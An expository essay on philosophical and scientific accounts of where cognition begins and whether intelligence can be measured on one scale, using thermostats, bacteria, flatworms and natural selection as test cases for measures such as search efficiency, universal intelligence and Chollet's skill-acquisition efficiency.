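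His other objection uses a patient, DF, who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. When experimenters showed her a slot in a disc, she couldn't tell them its angle or match it by hand, yet she could post a card through it without much difficulty. Elpidorou argues that posting the card is cognitive behaviour, although no belief about the angle seems to explain it. A defender could say that DF did have a reason, because she wanted to do what the experimenter asked. That explains why she reached for the slot, but not how she managed the harder task of turning the card to the correct angle.

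### A goal of one's own

Another proposal starts from bodies rather than beliefs. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. The system must define its own individuality, meaning its own activity separates it from its surroundings. It must be an active source of what it does. It must also regulate what it does in relation to norms, so that it can succeed or fail. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions because it treats having a goal and adjusting behaviour to pursue it as separate. In both versions, a system that lacks any condition has no agency, though Abel and colleagues think a graded version is possible.

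The condition of individuality excludes most machines. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think a robot, too, is usually an individual only because people see that its parts hold together and that the whole does something a designer finds useful. They quote Hans Jonas, who distinguished serving a purpose from having one, as saying that people give an artefact its identity. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end, so some things must distinguish themselves.

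It is harder to say what makes something the source of its own activity. Barandiaran and colleagues consider requiring the system to supply the energy, but a gliding bird is acting when it steers with slight movements of its wings, even though the wind carries it. They also find problems with looking for changes in the system that regularly come before changes around it. Even a satisfactory account of the source wouldn't be enough to define action. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the patient but isn't an attempt to do anything, so the condition about norms is also needed.

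A thermostat fails this test because nothing it does determines whether the heater is part of it. An electrician can count the heater either way. *E. coli* passes, since it builds its own membrane, swims, and dies if it stops maintaining itself. It can also go wrong by its own standard, as when it swims towards molecules that resemble a sugar but can't be digested.

A lineage is harder to classify. It dies out if its members stop reproducing, so in that respect it is more like a bacterium than a thermostat. But only its members act, and selection doesn't compare them with a target. In species that reproduce sexually, a lineage also has no clear boundary.

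Barandiaran and colleagues find agency in protocells, which are very simple cell-like systems, and don't restrict it to living things. A machine that maintained itself could therefore qualify. Their final definition requires an agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. But a honey bee usually dies when it stings a mammal to defend its nest, and people sacrifice themselves for things they value. To cover such cases, the theory has to allow for norms that don't come from individual survival. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces a path from protocells to human autonomy, along which actions replace events and goals replace equilibria. Agency in this sense is an incomplete threshold for cognition, however. It explains why things can go well or badly for a bacterium, but a system could have it and still know very little.

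### The thermostat's three beliefs

The American computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not especially useful, since anyone can find out how it works.

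When a lamp placed under a thermostat makes it misread the room's temperature, a householder can diagnose the fault without opening the case by saying that the thermostat "thinks" the room is warm. McCarthy notes that programmers often diagnose faults as false beliefs in the same way. He also holds that ascribing a belief to a machine must distinguish its present state from others it could be in. This excludes a stone, because people would have to ascribe the same belief to it whatever happened to it.

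The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. In Searle's account, quoted by Futility Closet (2024), McCarthy answered that it had three: that it's too hot, that it's too cold, and that it's just right. Searle admired his courage, but in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he treated the claim as a reduction to absurdity. He argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this fact is false. He added that people hold beliefs strongly or weakly, anxiously or dogmatically, and that nobody would look for any of these qualities in a piece of metal on a wall.

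Searle's argument has force if McCarthy means that a thermostat believes things just as a person does. A person who believes that the room is cold might put on a jumper, look for an open window, complain, or worry about the pipes, whereas a thermostat only turns on the heater. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold therefore conveys much less than saying it of a person, which counts against McCarthy by his own standard of legitimacy. He could reply that he ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and that a thermostat has few of them. He says, for example, that machines built so far rarely have beliefs about beliefs.

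Searle rejected that reply, which makes belief a matter of degree. In his Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters and produces convincing answers without understanding any of them. Searle held that adding more instructions wouldn't help, because the symbols would still mean nothing to the person, and that a more complicated thermostat would have the same defect. He thought that brains produce meaning through their particular biology, but he didn't say which features of that biology matter, so we can't use his argument to judge how close the chemical tags in *E. coli* come to being beliefs.

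McCarthy's criterion gives a clearer result for the *Pseudomonas* lineage. Saying that the lineage "believes" its conditions will soon change again suggests a flexibility it doesn't have. A person with that belief would give it up on learning that the experiment had ended, but the lineage would keep producing mutants until selection had slowly changed it.

### Relations between relations

Three psychologists, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, dispute Darwin's claim that humans differ from other animals only in degree. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), they accept that human bodies and brains evolved gradually but argue that human minds work in a fundamentally different way from those of other animals. Other animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. On this view, only humans reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy.

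Psychologists often test whether an animal can match relations by showing it two identical shapes, AA, and asking it to choose between BB and CD. None of the new shapes looks like A, so the animal has to recognize that AA and BB are both pairs of identical shapes. Baboons and pigeons can learn to tell arrays of sixteen identical pictures from arrays of sixteen different ones, but they do much worse when the arrays contain only a few pictures. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals respond to how varied the display is. They argue that animals are similarly limited in dealing with hidden causes and with what another animal is thinking.

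The main replies are that some animals pass the test and that humans may pass it with the help of words. A few baboons have since learned to match pairs, after many thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and her colleagues reported that two hooded crows that had learned to match identical items could also match pairs, without any training on relations. Chimpanzees can do it too if they have first learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues could say that the tokens make the problem easier, since the animal then only has to match one token with another. But human children may depend on words such as "same" in a similar way. If so, part of the break between humans and other animals comes from tools that humans learn to use rather than from a separate kind of brain.

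Even if the break is real, it doesn't mark the beginning of cognition. Dogs fall below it, along with the thermostat, *E. coli* and the lineage, yet a dog that remembers where it buried a bone is using information to guide action. Penn and colleagues were trying to explain what is special about human thought, so their line need not coincide with Adams's or Barandiaran's.

### Does memory in a bacterium explain what memory in a person explains?

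The philosopher Carrie Figdor raises a different objection, which applies to many claims that cognition is widespread. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that in 2022 she criticised the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions" in research on basal cognition. Biologists identify a trait partly by its evolutionary history and by the structures that carry it out. Bats and bees both use wings to fly, but a bat's wing is a modified forelimb and a bee's isn't a limb. Figdor argues that cognitive functions likewise evolve together with particular structures, so researchers can't simply take the term "memory" from the study of animals with brains and apply it to bacteria.

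*Do bacteria think?* (2007), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, illustrates a similar worry with an imagined example. Someone notices that what some ants do in their nest resembles baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name is harmless until somebody uses the official rules of baseball to predict what the ants will do next. The same mistake is possible with a real organism, *E. coli*, which "remembers" the chemical concentration of a few seconds ago. It would be wrong to infer from the word that the bacterium can recall yesterday's meal.

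Chis-Ciure and Levin judge cognitive terms by which research tools work on a system. They answer that if methods for studying learning lead to discoveries about cells, then applying the word "learning" to cells has been useful. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't fully answer Figdor, because the same method can be useful for two things that differ in kind, as when engineers use the same equations for springs and electrical circuits.

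How much history matters depends on what someone wants to explain. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their camera-like eyes separately, but the same optics explain why a badly shaped lens blurs the image in both. Their retinas are laid out differently, and only evolutionary history explains why vertebrates have a blind spot. Negative feedback is like the lens, because it overshoots for the same reasons in a torpedo and in a cell. Human memory, with its links to language and its typical distortions, is probably more like the retina. Figdor's objection is therefore strongest against claims that apply a rich psychological term in its full sense to other systems, and weaker against the claim that a thermostat and a bacterium both correct errors.

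### Dennett's ladder

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett accepts that minds developed gradually, but he describes a ladder of four kinds of creature, with something new becoming possible at each step. The kinds differ in where a creature tests an action before relying on it.

| Creature | Where it tests a candidate action | What a bad candidate costs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | In the world, over generations | The creature's life or its offspring |
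| Skinnerian | In the world, within one lifetime | Time, food or pain, and sometimes life |
| Popperian | In its imagination | A moment's delay |
| Gregorian | In its imagination, with words, numbers, maps and other borrowed tools | A moment's delay, often for someone else |

In Daniel Dennett's classification, a Darwinian creature is born with its responses fixed, and selection removes those whose responses don't work. A Skinnerian creature, named after B. F. Skinner, tries various actions and repeats those that bring a reward. A Popperian creature can reject an action without performing it. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A Gregorian creature also uses tools that others have made. It is named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who remarked that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a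 source of it.

Testing actions in imagination first can make a creature much more likely to survive. Suppose that each mistaken action has a one in ten chance of killing the creature. If it makes ten mistakes before it finds the right action, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it can rule out eight of them in its imagination, leaving only two, its chance rises to 81%. This works only if the imagined world resembles the real one well enough, so a Popperian creature needs some kind of model of its surroundings.

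*E. coli* is mostly a Darwinian creature. When the temperature rises, as it does when the bacterium enters a warm animal, the cell begins to turn down its use of oxygen before the oxygen runs out. The lineage acquired this apparent foresight over many generations, and no individual cell learned the connection between warmth and oxygen. When Ilias Tagkopoulos and his colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions where warmth came with more oxygen instead of less, the response weakened over roughly a hundred generations.

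The cell tries out directions as it swims, but its memory is too short for it to become a better searcher. The disputed experiments on *Paramecium* matter because if single cells can learn that a signal predicts food, some of them are Skinnerian.

A thermostat has one response and never tries another, so it isn't on the ladder. Ashby's homeostat tries settings and keeps one that works, which puts it at the bottom of the Skinnerian rung, though it doesn't retain a setting once it moves to another. A lineage's births and deaths are the tests that Darwinian creatures go through, so the lineage isn't itself a creature on the ladder. As a whole, though, it works much like a Skinnerian creature, since it tries variants and repeats those that succeed. Because it has nothing like the Popperian creature's imagination, it can't pass through worse designs to reach a better one.

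The ladder simplifies nature. A human can act from reflex, habit and planning within a minute, and so be on every rung. Creatures on the same rung also differ greatly, since one animal may foresee a single step and another a dozen. The ladder therefore has distinct rungs with differences of degree within each, but anyone who uses it still has to show that a particular animal has reached a particular rung.

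### A gradual history with real steps

A process without sudden jumps can produce differences in kind. For example, if a device corrects a room's temperature once a minute, an engineer can increase the correction as slowly as she likes, but once it reaches twice the gap between the actual and target temperatures, the room never settles. A room with a correction of 1.999 times the gap would eventually settle and one with 2.001 times the gap wouldn't, but somebody who watched for only 20 minutes could hardly tell them apart.

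The history of life could include changes of this sort. Each generation may have been only slightly better than its parents at storing information, until organisms could use what they had stored to test an action. The intermediate forms may then have died out, leaving a gap between living species even though their ancestry was continuous.

Solé and colleagues look for such gaps by placing systems in a space whose axes are the complexity of their spatial organisation, information processing and development. They find clusters separated by large empty regions. These clusters are weak evidence that there are real kinds, because Solé and colleagues place the systems relative to one another rather than by measurement, and they think much of the empty space reflects what happened to evolve and what laboratories can build.

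A better reason to accept a threshold is that it explains more than the cases people used to draw it. The freezing point of water does this, because water below it stops flowing and becomes ice, which bears weight, floats and splits pipes. A threshold that only sorts systems into "cognitive" and "not cognitive" explains nothing else about them.

Cognition may begin with Popperian creatures, which can try out actions in imagination before taking them. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, the rats needed only about a day to make as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. If rats only repeated actions that had brought a reward, they would have learned nothing in the first ten days, so they must have stored information about the maze before they had any use for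 it. The experiment doesn't show that they imagined their routes, but a creature that could do so would need this kind of stored information.

Adams's condition about aspects could also mark a real difference between animals if it went with a particular ability. A person who represents things under aspects can be surprised to learn that her new neighbour wrote her favourite book, and can then connect everything she knew about the neighbour with everything she knew about the author. If only some animals can make that kind of connection, the difference would still be among creatures that already remember and learn, so it would be a poor place to say that cognition begins.

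## Can degrees of intelligence be put on one scale?

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose to measure how much better than blind chance a system is at reaching its goal, rather than look for a line between mechanism and cognition. They want to place amoebae, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same scale. If their measure works, "partly intelligent" can mean having a particular score.

### Search efficiency

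Chis-Ciure and Levin start from the theory of human problem-solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. Newell and Simon described a puzzle as a set of possible states and the moves between them, so solving it means searching for a path to a goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this to a problem space with five parts. The right-hand column shows the parts for a thermostat that can both heat and cool.

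| Part | What it covers | For a thermostat set to 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in | Room temperatures in whole degrees |
| Operators | The moves between states, each with a cost | Warm or cool the room by 1 °C, which takes a minute |
| Constraints | The moves that are impossible | The room can't get colder than 0 °C |
| Evaluation | How good or bad each state is | The gap between the room and 20 °C |
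| Horizon | How far ahead the system looks | It doesn't look ahead |

A blind search picks at random among the possible moves. If $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal that way, and $\tau_{\text{system}}$ is the average cost for the system itself, then the search efficiency is

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{system}}}$$

A system with a K of 2 reaches the goal using a hundredth of the resources that blind search needs, and each further point cuts that by another factor of ten. A K of zero means the system does no better than blind search, and a negative K means it does worse.

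For example, a room at 12 °C is eight steps from 20 °C, so the thermostat needs 8 minutes. A device that heated or cooled at random would take 256 minutes on average, 32 times as long, which gives the thermostat a K of about 1.5. If the room could get as cold as −20 °C, the random device would take 576 minutes on average, and the thermostat's K would rise to about 1.9 even though the thermostat itself had not changed.

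### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin work out K for two organisms. The first is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical signal. In their model it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. For the blind search they use an amoeba that wanders with no signal to follow. The time that takes is roughly

$$\tau_{\text{blind}} \approx \frac{L^2}{D}$$

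where $L$ is the distance and $D$ measures how quickly wandering cells spread out. Experiments put $D$ between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, so the blind search takes between 250 and 333 minutes. They give the amoeba that follows the signal 100 seconds. It is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient, with a K of 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula halves the blind time, which lowers K by 0.3.

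The comparison is sensible because the two amoebae differ only in whether they have a direction to follow. But 100 seconds looks too short, since it requires a speed of 60 micrometres a minute and these cells usually crawl at closer to 10. At 10 micrometres a minute, K is about 1.5, the same as the thermostat's.

K also depends on the distance to the food, because the blind time grows with the square of that distance while the directed time grows only in proportion to it. If the food were ten times as far away and the signal still reached the amoeba, the amoeba's K would be one point higher, even though the cell and its behavior would be the same.

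The second model concerns the flatworm that loses its head in barium and grows one that tolerates it. The new head is complete by day 37. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between ordinary and adapted heads, and Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that survival depends on changing the activity of the right ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination per division, about once every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, which gives a K of about 21.

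They call this estimate very conservative, since the blind search uses 100,000 cells at once and only has to consider genes already known to respond. But nobody has measured how many genes have to change, and K depends heavily on that number.

| Genes that have to change | Combinations | K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 43.7 |

The model also assumes that only one combination works. If a million of them did, K would fall by about 6.

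A more important assumption is that the ten changes help only when they occur together. If each one helped a little by itself, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes singly in one round of division, keep the best change and repeat. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, about a third of the time the worm took. The worm's K of 21 would then be no evidence of anything cleverer than trial and error that keeps partial successes. Researchers could find out whether the changes help individually by changing the genes one at a time and testing whether the cells cope better.

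### A trivial procedure with a very high score

A box with 1,000 on-off switches illustrates the difficulty. Each switch clicks when it is right, like the dials on the lock that illustrated Ashby's arithmetic, so a child can open the box in at most 2,000 trials. A blind search through the settings would take about 10³⁰¹ trials. The child's procedure therefore has a K of about 298, far above the flatworm's, yet requires only patience. If the switches don't click, the same child does no better than chance, and K is at most zero.

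Natural selection benefits from clicks in the same way. Suppose a genome has 1,000 sites, each with a better and a worse variant, and each better variant gives a 3% advantage whatever the other sites contain. On the earlier figures, a mutation that will spread takes about 1,700 generations to appear in a population of 100,000, and about 770 more to spread. Even if selection improved the sites one at a time, it would finish in about 2.5 million generations. A blind search that tried 100,000 random genomes per generation would need about 10²⁹⁶ generations, so selection has a K of about 290. But if the only way to a better design passes through a harmful mutation, selection is slower than a walk that ignores fitness, and its K is negative.

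So K seems to measure the structure of the task at least as much as the system. Adding a single move can also change K completely. Suppose unscrewing the back opens the box. A blind search that picks at random among 1,001 moves will find this move after about 1,001 tries. A thief who thinks of it at once has a K of 3. The child who works through the switches now has a K of about −0.3 instead of 298.

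People often solve a problem by finding an option they didn't start with, and other organisms may do the same. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* that living things constantly rebuild the spaces they search. The immune system, for instance, makes new antibodies for substances it has never encountered. Chis-Ciure and Levin also call this ability to alter the problem space a fingerprint of biological intelligence. But K is defined only for a fixed problem space, so it can't measure the ability to change that space.

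Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate part of this objection. They insist that K has meaning only relative to a specified problem space, that the blind search must have the same moves and costs as the system, and that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. Their own hard case is a piece of brain with 10,000 nerve cells and a million connections. A blind search could explore the strengths of the connections, the rates at which the cells fire, or entire sequences of firing, and each choice changes the number of states by orders of magnitude. They see it as a virtue of K that using it forces researchers to state such choices openly.

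That is a good defence of K for comparing two systems on one task. But in that case the blind search cancels out:

$$K_1 - K_2 = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}$$

If two amoebae are looking for the same food, ranking them by K gives the same order as ranking them by how long they take. The comparison with blind search affects the ranking only when the tasks differ, and then K depends on the size of the task as well as the system's ability. So a K of 21 for the flatworm and 2 for the amoeba doesn't show that the flatworm is more intelligent.

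K also doesn't show whether a system has a goal. William James's iron filings reach the magnet far sooner than they would by drifting at random, so they score well if someone counts reaching the magnet as their goal. They fail only when a card is in the way. Chis-Ciure and Levin adopt James's definition of intelligence and allow for unforeseen obstacles in their theory, but the amoeba in their model meets none. Averaging K over many versions of a task, with different routes blocked, would come closer to what James meant.

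### All possible tasks at once

One way to avoid choosing a single task is to include every task. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, up to a total of 1 in any environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and simpler ones count for more:

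$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-\ell(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of agent $\pi$, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $\ell(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each additional bit in that program halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. A chess machine that scored 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would total about 0.000001. A simple learner that scored 0.6 in the first two and nothing in the third would total 0.094. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

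Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits them and gives 58. Intelligence tests reward the simple answer, and they want their measure to do the same on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights have a large effect. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet these environments contribute almost nothing to the total.

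A thermostat would do very badly on this measure because it does not respond to reward. It does well in an environment that rewards heating when it is cold, and badly in one that penalizes it. The second environment takes hardly any longer to describe than the first, so the thermostat's total score should be close to that of an agent that acts at random.

Natural selection responds to something like reward, since variants that leave more offspring become more common whatever the reason. It therefore resembles Legg and Hutter's simpler learners and would fail where they fail. In one of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting, nothing for climbing, and a large reward for sliding down afterwards. Rewards halve with every round. An agent that always rests collects about 0.06 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 0.33. An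 agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom unless it climbs by accident. Selection fails in the same way when a gain in fitness requires a temporary loss first.

The main weakness of the measure is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect reasonable choices to make little difference. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), however, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a contrived language can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition achieves the highest possible score, as close to the minimum as one likes. They also proved that any rule a computer can follow scores close to the maximum in some language. A thermostat follows such a rule, so it too would score close to the maximum in some language.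 There is no agreed way to decide which language is the natural one, although nobody would choose such a contrived one in practice.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. One could estimate the score by testing an agent in a large sample of environments.

They also leave out what K measures, which is how efficiently an agent succeeds. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This seems right for energy and brain tissue but less convincing for the number of attempts, and their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from experience.

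### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence entirely as speed of learning. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things. A chess program, however, may play well only because its programmers supplied the knowledge or gave it millions of games to train on. Chollet says that they have then "bought" the skill, and that it is no evidence of the program's intelligence.

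He therefore asks how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it goes through, into new skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

A task's difficulty is high when the final test differs greatly from the training. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

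A thermostat scores zero, however well it controls the temperature, because it never acquires a skill. The homeostat acquires one whenever it finds a setting that works, but it starts from scratch the next time. Natural selection scores above zero, since a population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic, but its ratio is very low because the experience in the denominator includes the lives and deaths of perhaps billions of cells.

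The *Pseudomonas* lineages that evolved an easily mutated site are harder to score. Once they had the site, they switched type more reliably, so they seem to have become better learners. But one could also say that the site is knowledge of which gene to change, and knowledge counts against a system in this formula. Chollet excludes only prior knowledge about the world and counts inherited ways of learning as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary between them is subjective. Our ability to find our way around a flat surface, for instance, could be classed as either.

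A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to efficient learning. An experienced doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis seems to be using her intelligence, even if she learned slowly and is learning nothing new. Chollet could answer that she is generalising to some extent, because she is applying her knowledge to a case she hasn't seen before, but by his definition a quick student would still be more intelligent than she is.

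Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't think there is one absolute scale of intelligence. Efficiency always depends on a range of tasks, and he sees no objective way to value one range over another. Human abilities are narrower than they seem to us. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet recommends measuring machines against people on tasks that matter to people, which is reasonable for an engineer but gives little guidance about a bacterium.

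He also thinks that evolution, like markets and science, meets the broad definitions of intelligence, and that we withhold the word simply because they aren't human enough. On his own definition, a better reason to hesitate is how much experience evolution needs.

| Measure | Thermostat | Natural selection | What can change the score of the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search efficiency (K) | About 1.5 for warming a room from 12 °C to 20 °C | About 290 for 1,000 independent sites, below zero if the route passes through a harmful mutation | The size of the task and the list of possible moves |
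| Universal intelligence | Close to an agent that acts at random | Low, but above the thermostat | The programming language |
| Efficiency of acquiring skills | Zero | Above zero, but very low | The range of tasks, and what counts as prior knowledge |

All three rank natural selection above the thermostat on tasks where small improvements add up. They differ in how far above they place it, and there is no way to convert between them.

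### The size of a goal

Levin has also proposed measuring a system by its cognitive light cone, which is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that a signal from it could reach or that could have sent a signal to it. In Pezzulo and Levin's version, the goals of a single cell extend over a few micrometres and a few minutes. A group of salamander cells can pursue a much larger goal, such as rebuilding a whole limb after an injury. A person can pursue a goal that extends beyond their own death, such as stabilising world food prices over the next century.

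This captures the size of a system's goals, which K leaves out. An amoeba that found its food with perfect efficiency would still care only about what was next to it. But the size of a goal is different from the ability to reach it. A ten-year-old who writes letters calling for world peace has a larger goal than an engineer who wants to repair one bridge.

Physical size also gives odd results for machines. A thermostat in a cathedral regulates a far larger space than a bacterium does, but moving it there from a bathroom doesn't make its goal more sophisticated. Pezzulo and Levin can avoid this result because their cone covers more than space and time. It also includes the complexity of the goals, the variety of means for reaching them and the range of other beings whose welfare the system takes into account. The thermostat ranks well below the bacterium on several of these dimensions. But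 a cone with so many dimensions has no single size, and Pezzulo and Levin themselves say that the dimensions need not increase together.

Natural selection is the most awkward case. It acts over whole continents and millions of years, so if it had a goal on that scale, its cone would be enormous. But if fitness isn't a goal, as the example of the trees that shade one another suggests, natural selection has no cone. The measure therefore can't help decide whether evolution has goals, because we have to know that before we can draw the cone.

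### One dimension or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that intelligence is a matter of degree but reject every attempt to put it on one scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but see no way to sort and weight the very many possible goals and environments that isn't arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different one. Their main concern is with computer programs that far surpass people at some tasks and fail at easy ones, but they make the same point about animals. It would be unfair to call humans stupid because they can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation.

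Which animal ranks as more intelligent can depend on how each ability is weighted. Suppose a dog scores 8 for memory and 3 for detours, and a squirrel scores 4 and 8. The squirrel scores higher, 12 to 11, if the two abilities count equally, but the dog scores higher, 19 to 16, if memory counts double.

Without weights for the dimensions of intelligence, one system counts as more intelligent than another only if it leads on every dimension. If their abilities vary independently and at random, the chance that one of them leads on all $n$ dimensions is $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 in 4 for three dimensions and 1 in 512 for ten.

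The best reply to this argument is that real abilities aren't independent. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a single general factor. But a pattern within one species doesn't necessarily hold across species. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim better than average, so a general measure of human fitness makes sense, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a cheetah is fitter than a tuna.

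Solé and colleagues map systems instead of ranking them. They propose one space for systems without nerve cells, one for systems with nervous systems and their artificial counterparts, and one for people working together with artificial intelligence. The first space has axes for spatial layout, information processing and development, and it includes bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown lumps of tissue, and small mobile constructs that biologists build from frog cells. Such a map can show which combinations of traits occur and which never do, which a single score would hide.

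But people can dispute the choice of axes as much as the choice of weights. An axis for development makes sense for a slime mould or a lump of tissue, but a thermostat doesn't develop, and it isn't clear what it would mean for natural selection to develop. Someone interested in James's definition might prefer an axis for how many routes a system can find to one goal.

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, describes three nested levels of intelligence. The lowest is choosing the best action now, the next adds learning over a lifetime, and the highest adds language, self-awareness and other abilities found in humans. Each level includes everything the lower ones require, so the levels can be ranked without weighting abilities against each other. But most of the disputed cases only approximate the lowest or middle level, and the nesting provides no way to compare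 two approximations.

### The ladder of nature

People have long arranged living things on a ladder, from plants at the bottom through simple animals and mammals to humans at the top. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), the artist James Bridle argues that evolution is a tree, and that intelligence has flowered all over it rather than only on the highest branches. The ancestors of living bacteria have been evolving for as long as ours, so these bacteria aren't an early stage on the way to becoming human.

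This is a good objection to treating a ranking as a history, but it doesn't rule out a scale. Body weight also varies all over the tree of life, yet a whale still weighs more than a mouse. Whether intelligence can be put on one scale depends on whether it is one quantity, as weight is, and the shape of the tree has no bearing on that.

A different objection is that people designed the scale to suit themselves. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* observes that researchers have compared animals with human infants and favoured tasks that suit human strengths, such as hand-eye coordination. Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* goes further, describing intelligence as a shortcut humans use to notice qualities they value in one another, as subjective as beauty. Biased tests are a reason to design better ones, and researchers have done so, for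 example by giving slime moulds a barrier to crawl around instead of a lever to press. The comparison with beauty is too strong because, although somebody had to decide that getting round barriers was worth measuring, whether a slime mould succeeds doesn't depend on who is watching.

Some comparisons don't need a scale. Like a thermostat, the homeostat corrects small disturbances, but it can also recover from crossed wires, so by James's standard it is more intelligent than the thermostat. A honey bee and a slime mould, however, differ in so many ways that there may be no answer to which is more intelligent.

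## Is the goal in the system or in the eye of the observer?

To measure how well a system reaches its goal, we first have to decide what the goal is. A person can usually tell us theirs. With an amoeba, a thermostat or natural selection, an observer has to decide, and two observers may decide differently. If nothing about the system makes one of them right, its degree of intelligence depends partly on the observer.

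### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) approached the problem by describing three ways someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the computer's move from the laws of nature and the state of every circuit. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, the player works through the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job. This is quicker, but it fails if a part breaks. From the intentional stance, the player asks which move would be best for someone who wanted to win and knew the position, and expects the computer to make it. This is quicker still, but it also fails if the program plays badly.

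One person can switch between these stances without contradiction, treating the computer as an opponent during the game, as a design when improving the program, and as a physical object when noticing that it isn't plugged in. Dennett concluded that choosing a stance is a practical decision, neither right nor wrong in itself. He thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced, because someone who speaks only of its stored information and goal settings will make the same predictions.

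He also explained why the intentional stance works so well on living things. An explorer on a distant planet might find creatures unlike any on Earth. If natural selection has shaped them, she can expect them to do mostly what helps them survive and reproduce. Once she knows what feeds them and what kills them, she can start predicting what they will do.

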